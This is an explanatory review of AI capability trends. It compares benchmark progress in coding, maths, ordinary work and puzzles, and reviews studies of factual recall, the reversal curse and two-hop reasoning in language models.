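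In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think model scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 on that year's problems, based on its own grading.

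Computer use has improved as well. Margondai and colleagues report that the human advantage has been shrinking on OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, and developers now report results on a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. No conversion exists from these scores to human time, so they don't show whether computer use is still two years behind software. METR's figures for computer use and self-driving are more than a year old and may no longer hold.

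### Where progress has sped up

The rate of progress on a test can also be compared with the earlier rate on the same test. The ratio between the two rates does not depend on how much a point is worth, so no conversion between tests is necessary. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. It used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line.

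Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | A jump, a new speed, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant speed, or one change |
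| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speed rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit old scores closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier models' scores and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test until it had used all the data. It also left out observations to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single result.

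Improvement on all three measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, had sped up. Fitting one line to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and another to other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves forecast individual measures about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

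Progress on WeirdML V2 had not sped up, and a single straight line forecast it best. WeirdML is a programming test, so this difference in rates is within coding, not between coding and other abilities. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting, which could explain the steady pace. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

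The three measures that sped up come mostly from programming and mathematics, which is why Epoch AI warns about tasks whose answers are harder to check. The same limit applies to METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that the finding covers the kinds of tasks researchers can easily measure.

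### Progress on ordinary work

People can judge answers that a program can't check. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to assess how well language models did tasks from the workers' own occupations. The researchers took tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue, keeping those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these into 12,078 specific assignments, gave each to five of 41 models, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to what a hypothetical manager would think of it. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

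Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Models are improving faster at ordinary work than at coding when progress is measured by how long the tasks take people, but much more slowly when it is measured by the odds of success. The length of ordinary tasks that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates for software. But their success rate rose from 60% to 70% over five quarters, which raised the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.3, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On SWE-bench, the odds multiplied by 5.8.

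The two units give different results because the success rate in the workers' study barely depends on how long a task takes. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's original data. When the curve of success against task length is this flat, a small rise in success on every task greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 60%. If the curve were as steep as METR's, the same yearly rise in success would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates because a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with almost no additional automation.

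Their data also allow occupations to be compared on one measure, the share of answers that were usable. In computer and mathematical jobs this was 55.6%, below the average for all jobs. It was 49.8% in legal work and 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models brought broadly similar improvements across these groups, with a few exceptions. This is the most direct evidence so far that language models can improve at about the same rate on different kinds of work.

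Coding and other work may still improve at different rates in other settings. The study's assignments contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They could not open files, run a program or correct it after a failed test, as they do on SWE-bench. The study leaves out much of what makes models useful to programmers, so its results would not show faster improvement on these tasks.

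OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks, where models can use tools. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

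Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures undermine forecasts based on METR's chart, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. The growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes in March to 130 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie well outside the range of task lengths. Still, the calculation shows how agents could improve quickly on hard tasks while staying unreliable on easier ones.

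Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences and has since widened its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results show that judgement lags behind coding, but we can't tell from a single round of testing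 whether it is improving more slowly or just started from further behind.

### Rapid gains on unfamiliar puzzles

Puzzles that require little knowledge have long been a favourite example of what language models cannot do. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, was meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while the best models scored below 5% at release. Margondai and colleagues cite it as one of the more durable human advantages, because the best commercial systems were still far behind people at the end of 2025.

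Scores on its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, have since risen very quickly. Kaliaperumal reports that the record went from 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two models came out fifteen days apart in July 2026. Low scores on unfamiliar puzzles evidently did not mean that progress on them would be slow.

A benchmark score can depend partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps through the task. METR cautions that many public leaderboards mix different harnesses, so their scores may not be comparable between models. METR's own time horizon estimates shifted when it changed its testing software. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, a difference well within the margin of error.

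Developers may also train on similar puzzles. Kaliaperumal notes that Claude Opus 5 did no better, within statistical error, than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Witness, an independent set of puzzles that developers had not seen, so its lead on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly, if at all. The rapid rise is therefore strong evidence that developers can quickly close a particular gap once they target it, but weaker evidence that general reasoning improved by the same amount.

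### No trend for knowledge generalisation

None of these series measures knowledge generalisation. SWE-bench and METR's software tasks let a model read the files it is working on, and the workers' assignments supplied the relevant information in the prompt. ARC-AGI puzzles require almost no stored facts. MMLU and GPQA require stored facts, but neither isolates the ability to use them in new ways.

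Human time would also be a poor unit for measuring knowledge generalisation. A person who knows the name of Tom Cruise's mother can name either one within seconds when given the other, so METR's method would treat the two questions as equally difficult, although their difficulty for GPT-4 was very different. METR ran into a similar problem with questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so METR left the benchmark out of its main comparison. Success rates on a fixed set of questions would better measure how quickly models improve at using what they know.

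## How many facts models can recall, and what that depends on

A model has to store a fact before it can use that fact in a new way, so limits on factual recall also limit knowledge generalisation. Recall is easier to track than generalisation because researchers can ask every model the same questions and count the correct answers.

### Scores without web search

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test how well models answer short factual questions from memory. Most of its 4,326 questions are about obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the official answers were wrong and that many questions were nearly identical. For example, 119 were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

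To make SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed repetitive and ambiguous questions, along with those whose sources restrict how AI companies use their content. They also balanced the topics and set a range of acceptable answers for questions about quantities. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, such as which university awarded David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. Only about 7% take more than one step to answer, so scores depend mainly on recall. The benchmark is useful only for testing models without web search, since models that can search get nearly everything right.

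The table below uses Haas and colleagues' results, plus a later score for Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind (2025).

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
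| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 72.1% | up to 27.9% | up to 27.9% |

Google DeepMind gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.5%, within a point of Haas and colleagues' figure, so combining the two sources is reasonable.

On SimpleQA Verified, the odds of a right answer rose over 18 months from 0.52 for GPT-4o to 2.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, a factor of about 2.9 a year. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds rose by a factor of about 5.8 a year. Coding ability didn't necessarily grow faster, because the same gain in ability raises the odds more on a benchmark with a steeper slope. If SWE-bench Verified's slope were 1.65 times as steep as SimpleQA Verified's, equal growth in ability would produce both rates.

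The choice of questions also exaggerates the gain since GPT-4o. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o and two other models had got wrong. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on their questions than on the original SimpleQA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5 points higher. The change of questions accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the two models.

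Progress also varied between companies. GPT-5, a new flagship model, answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Google's gain in the same year was large and does not seem to be specific to SimpleQA Verified. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 39% on that benchmark and by 35% on a separate Google test of recall in the FACTS suite.

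### Guessing and declining

A model that is unsure can guess or decline to answer, and developers influence which it does. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on safety tests published in April 2025, gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The o3 model answered 33% of the questions wrong and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

o3 made more errors than o1, but it also got more questions right, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The increase in errors is therefore poor evidence that o3 had less knowledge. o4-mini got fewer questions right than either model, 36%, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models having less world knowledge.

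GPT-5 Mini, OpenAI's next small model after o4-mini, gave wrong answers to 23.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions, down from 73.5% for o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer 59.6% of them. It also got fewer right than o4-mini. The larger GPT-5 still attempted nearly all the questions, and its error rate was only four points below o3's.

Claude models decline to answer so often that their raw scores are a poor measure of how many facts they can recall. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, but it was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, about the same as GPT-5. If it had guessed on the rest, its score would have been 19% if every guess was wrong and 54% if the guesses were as accurate as its other answers. The true figure is probably in between, because a model is more likely to skip questions it can't answer correctly.

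The same problem affects a comparison of models on FACTS. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores without search of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude models tend to be better at software than at other things, but these scores alone don't show that Anthropic improved coding and neglected facts, because some of the difference may come from Claude's habit of declining to answer. On FACTS questions where the models could search the web, the gap between Gemini and Claude was only about 11 points.

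To make models more comparable, Epoch AI has told them since August 2026 that wrong answers carry no penalty and asked for a best guess (*SimpleQA Verified*). Before the change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With the instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% across the retested models.

Epoch AI withdrew its earlier scores at the same time. Its new scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because models told to guess will get some extra questions right. The table therefore stops in late 2025 and cannot show whether recall kept pace with coding in 2026.

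### Why recall may depend more on model size

Within one generation of models, the smaller ones recall far fewer obscure facts. In Haas and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of questions correctly, while the faster and cheaper Flash and Flash Lite versions answered 27.8% and 10.2%. Declining to answer explains little of this gap, since even Flash Lite attempted 84% of the questions. o4-mini also scored well below GPT-4o, although OpenAI released o4-mini 11 months later and promoted its skill in mathematics and coding. Evidently, a small model can become good at reasoning without learning many more facts.

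A model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies to estimate how much they could hold. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared about 100 times. Picking one name out of 1,024 equally likely names takes ten bits, so at two bits per parameter such a fact would need about five parameters. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. These estimates are rough upper limits, because the facts were artificial and repeated far more often than most facts in real training text.

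The experiments by Roberts and colleagues tested directly whether knowledge needs larger models than code does. The computing power that pretraining uses is approximately

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Their smallest budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. With that budget, a model of 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and one of 200 million on 5 billion. At each budget, they trained models of different sizes and fitted a U-shaped curve to the loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The lowest point of the curve marks the best size for that budget.

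Roberts and colleagues repeated this for 19 datasets of knowledge questions and code, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They formed their hypothesis on some of the datasets and checked it on the others. They compared their results with the model sizes that Meta had calculated to be best for general text when it developed Llama 3. The best model was larger than this reference for every knowledge test, but smaller and trained on more text for every code test.

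The training text could have caused this, because about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code, the best model size for code went up, but it matched the best size for knowledge only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. They suggest that models can compress code more easily but have to memorise facts one by one.

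The difference may matter less for today's largest models. In a related test, Roberts and colleagues compared the best model size for predicting general web text, which behaved like the knowledge questions, with the best size for predicting a collection of code. The two sizes differed by over 30% at the smallest compute budget. At each of the three largest budgets, the difference was much smaller but still over 10%. Leading models now use thousands of times more compute than the largest of these budgets, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference remains. Roberts and colleagues also changed the mix of training text only at the smallest budget.

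Two studies from 2026 looked for a similar pattern in finished models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They assumed that the chance of a right answer depends on a general ability, which matters for every benchmark, and a specific ability, which matters for only one:

probability of a right answer = σ(a × general ability + c × specific ability − difficulty)

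The weights a and c vary from question to question, and σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI. Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each ability changes when a model has ten times as many parameters, after adjusting for who submitted the model and what kind of post-training it had. Reliability is close to 1 when the estimated effect changes little across repeated samples of questions.

| Ability | Effect of ten times as many parameters | Reliability |
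|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (its hardest problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Model size improved general ability most, which partly explains why larger models did better at reasoning. MMLU-Pro was the only benchmark on which size had a large additional effect. Hardy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that size helps knowledge beyond its effect on general ability, but does little extra for complex reasoning.

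That reading depends heavily on how the study labels the benchmarks. It counts GPQA as a reasoning test, although GPQA's science questions also require a lot of knowledge. If size helped mainly by storing more facts, GPQA should also have shown a clear extra gain. The extra effect for MMLU-Pro is only moderately reliable. The study supports a special link between size and exam knowledge, but none of its six benchmarks tests coding, so it can't show whether coding depends less on size.

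In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, ranging from 2 billion to over 30 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks and averaged the results into a knowledge score and a reasoning score. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the largest model scored much higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. Asking models to write a chain of thought raised the reasoning score for 14 of the 16 models and the knowledge score for only nine.

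Wang and colleagues call the pattern descriptive because larger models may also differ in training data and design. They rescaled each score by the range between the worst and best results, so equal distances on the two scales may not represent equal progress.

In their tests on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", but adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option had little effect. Models often seem to recognise a right answer without being able to rule out the alternatives, so multiple-choice scores can overstate how much they could recall unaided.

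Of these three studies, Roberts and colleagues' experiments are the strongest evidence that knowledge and code need different resources, because they kept compute fixed and controlled the training text. The studies of finished models support the same conclusion about knowledge and cover larger models, but they have weaker controls. Together, the three studies make it plausible that a developer could improve coding for years, through reinforcement learning or training on more code, without improving small models' recall to a similar degree.

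### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model may fail to answer because it never stored the fact or because it cannot retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each question eight times.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, about 100 words on average. They asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. The model had to answer without a chain of thought, so it could not easily work out the fact from other information. They counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if the model got either task right more than half the time, excluding unclear answers.

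To check whether the model knew the fact, Calderon and colleagues removed the Wikipedia text and asked four questions, two that followed the order of the original sentence and two that reversed it. The model had to get all four right more than half the time. They ran this part of the test both with and without a chain of thought.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking first, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models' errors now come mainly from poor retrieval.

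However, some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99% of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. The Wikipedia text also gives the model clues about which fact to retrieve.

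The scoring cannot easily explain all of the recall failures. Even when Calderon and colleagues counted only questions in the original order, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded when it answered without thinking. Rewording the questions made no significant difference.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Recall was scored more strictly than encoding, which probably widens the gap between the two, but the results suggest that storing a fact is not enough to make it readily available.

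Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. Among models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. The facts don't require a chain of deductions, and the models became more consistent when they could think, so the improvement didn't come just from lucky hits among more varied guesses. Still, a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so the difference between encoded and unencoded facts doesn't rule out that thinking also helps through some inference.

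These results qualify the link between recall and model size. The share of facts that Gemma 3 had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Larger models stored much more, but a growing share of their errors came from failing to retrieve facts they had stored. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later account of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains may come less from enlarging models or adding data.

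That is plausible for Wikipedia facts in the best models, which already store nearly all of them. It is less certain for the more obscure facts in SimpleQA, or for smaller models such as Gemma 3 27B, which failed to store almost a quarter of the Wikipedia facts.

Better retrieval could also bring recall closer to the trend in coding. Developers already train models to write long chains of thought for mathematics and code, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this can also help models retrieve facts. But the best models needed to think first to recall 10% to 20% of the facts, and thinking takes extra computing time. The same model can therefore recall much less when it answers at once than when it has time to think, even though it has stored the same facts.

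## Whether models can use learned facts in new ways

Researchers test knowledge generalisation mainly by asking models to recall facts in reverse and to combine several facts. Models do much worse at both when they must answer immediately than when they can write a chain of thought first.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training text, so they also ran a controlled experiment with invented facts. They used GPT-4 to make up people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, by continuing its training on a small set of new text containing these facts.

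The training text covered three groups of 30 people. The name always came before the description in one group and after it in another. The third group had sentences in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts work both ways. Each fact appeared in many wordings, because varied wording helps a model learn the fact and not just a sentence. The researchers then asked new questions, in both orders, about the people in the first two groups.

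| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |

The 50% figure is lower than 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

This failure is called the reversal curse. When the model had learned a name followed by a description and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This comparison revealed no learning of the reverse fact, even though it could have detected learning too weak to change the model's answers.

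Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger models did not give the right name a detectably higher probability. If this were true of all later models and training methods, performance on pure reversal would not trend upward, however fast coding improved.

The experiment used fine-tuning, and a model might store facts from pretraining differently. However, Berglund and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. They suggest that the cause is how training adjusts the weights. Training on a sentence that runs from A to B makes B more probable after A, but the adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model could later produce A from B.

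Many facts appear in both orders in ordinary training text, which hides the problem. It should be most noticeable with facts that people rarely state in reverse, such as the name of a celebrity's mother.

### Training that improves reversals

If models fail at reversals because their training never includes them, changing the training should help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two methods that train a model to predict A from B as well as B from A. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. The other method keeps the usual left-to-right prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence, so the model can use B from the copy with gaps to predict A in the full sentence.

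Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the models on many facts in both directions, to show that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts in only one direction.

| Type of fact | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with gaps | With A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
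| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary training scored close to 0% on all of them. On the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked-modelling scores come from BERT-Large, an old Google model with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right scores come from a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The results show that a small, old model can beat a much larger, newer one at reversals if its training suits the task. They don't show which method is better, because the two columns also use different models.

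The last column shows how limited the improvement is. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, so the models never had to predict it, reversal accuracy fell to zero. The models could apply an association from B to A to a new wording only if they had practised it in training, and they did not derive it from the forward fact.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined whether a model that answers in both directions stores one record of the fact or two. They compared the patterns of internal activity for a fact, its reverse and other facts. The pattern for the reverse was very different from the pattern for the original fact, in some comparisons about as different as the pattern for an unrelated fact. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the change in activity from a fact to its reverse. For the left-to-right method, the classifier could not distinguish this change from the change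 to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the models store each direction separately, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated link between the two.

If the models do store each direction separately, better reversal scores may reflect extra practice on each fact more than any general ability to turn facts round. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report a result that is harder to explain in this way. They invented couples and parent-child pairs, 100 of each, and fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training text contained three statements:

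- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test question was who Bob's wife is. The first two statements imply the answer, but the training text never states it. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%.

Ma and colleagues also prove that statements linking a name to itself can produce the reverse fact in a very simple language model. The table below illustrates this with one couple. Each number is the strength of the link from the name in the question to the name in the answer.

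| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the forward fact, from Alice to Bob. The 1s on the diagonal link each name to itself. The unknown x is the reverse fact, which the training text does not supply. In this simple model, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. For x between 0 and 1,

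nuclear norm = √(4 + (1 − x)²)

The norm is 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to a minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training fills in the reverse fact. If the training text contains only the forward fact, the diagonal entries are 0 and the norm is 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The full proof covers many couples and also represents the relations "husband" and "wife".

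The results from the real Llama model are more fragile than the proof suggests. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a number the model processes as a single token, but 10% when each name took three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on one training setting. When Ma and colleagues used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversals. Instead, it often learned a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The experiment shows that left-to-right models can form some reverse links without training on reversed facts, but it does not yet offer a practical way to achieve this for facts in normal training text.

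### Thinking before answering

Another weakness of methods that rewrite the training text is that they help only with the facts the developer has rewritten. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore tried to train models to reason about stored facts in general, and tested whether this ability carried over to facts outside that training.

The researchers started with hierarchies of invented categories, using made-up words in place of the real terms in facts such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about these categories. They then used a few worked examples to teach the model to recall related facts, question itself and check possible answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 974 questions to strengthen chains of thought that led to correct answers.

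The model also learned a second set of 7,140 documents, with different names and partly different properties, but Chaudhry and colleagues did not train it to reason about this set. For comparison, they tested data augmentation, in which a model reads the whole training set in its prompt and writes further facts that follow from it. These facts then become extra training text. They also applied this method only to the first set.

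On the first set, data augmentation helped with strict reversals, which can be answered only by reversing a learned fact. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this mostly to the extra text containing the test questions. On the second set, augmentation was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while the model trained to think kept nearly all of its advantage. It did especially well at combining the fact that a category belongs to a larger group with a property of that group. A skill learned on one set of facts can therefore improve the use of other facts, as one would expect if better general reasoning can help knowledge generalisation.

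Strict reversals remained hard when Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the test with 120 invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. With thinking, it sometimes succeeded by trial and error. For example, when asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and more than a dozen others because their descriptions did not fit.

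Each check uses a fact in the direction the model learned it, from name to description, so the model can find the answer without reversing the fact. But the model can still fail if it wrongly accepts or rejects a candidate, or never proposes the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues had to add training in which the model produced random names from the set, to make sure it could propose them.

Trial and error is feasible with 120 candidates, but real training text mentions millions of people, so a model would need clues to narrow the list, such as knowing that the person is a famous actor. Thinking is therefore least likely to help with obscure people, whose facts are also least likely to appear in both orders.

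### Combining two facts

A two-hop question requires two facts, and the model needs the first to look up the second. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then retrieve his wife, Yoko Ono. Without a chain of thought, it has to do both before it produces its first word.

The order in which a model stores the facts could make it impossible to combine them. A language model passes information through a stack of layers, from first to last. If the fact about *Imagine* were in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10, the model would identify Lennon only after passing the layer that stores the fact about his wife.

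However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined the two facts. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could link them without going through Lennon. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing people and cities. For example, the two facts might be that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the two-hop question would be where Russ's spouse was born.

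They invented 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training text included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

All four models could recall the separate facts and answered most two-hop questions correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose answer probabilities could be measured, the correct answer was also about as probable as an answer taken from a different question.

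Balesni and colleagues tested whether Llama failed because it stored the two facts of each chain in the wrong order. They trained the first fact into the model's early layers and the second into later layers, but accuracy did not improve. If storage order were the only problem, roughly half the chains should have worked even without this change, because half would be in the right order by chance. Training the model to represent the linking person, such as Hay, about a third of the way through its layers did not help either.

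Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently as the answer to "Who is Russ's spouse?" than as the subject of "Where was Hay born?", so the output of the first lookup may not work as the input for the second. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model could then read it as ordinary text. Research on real facts points to a similar problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models often retrieve the linking person or thing correctly but fail to use it in later layers.

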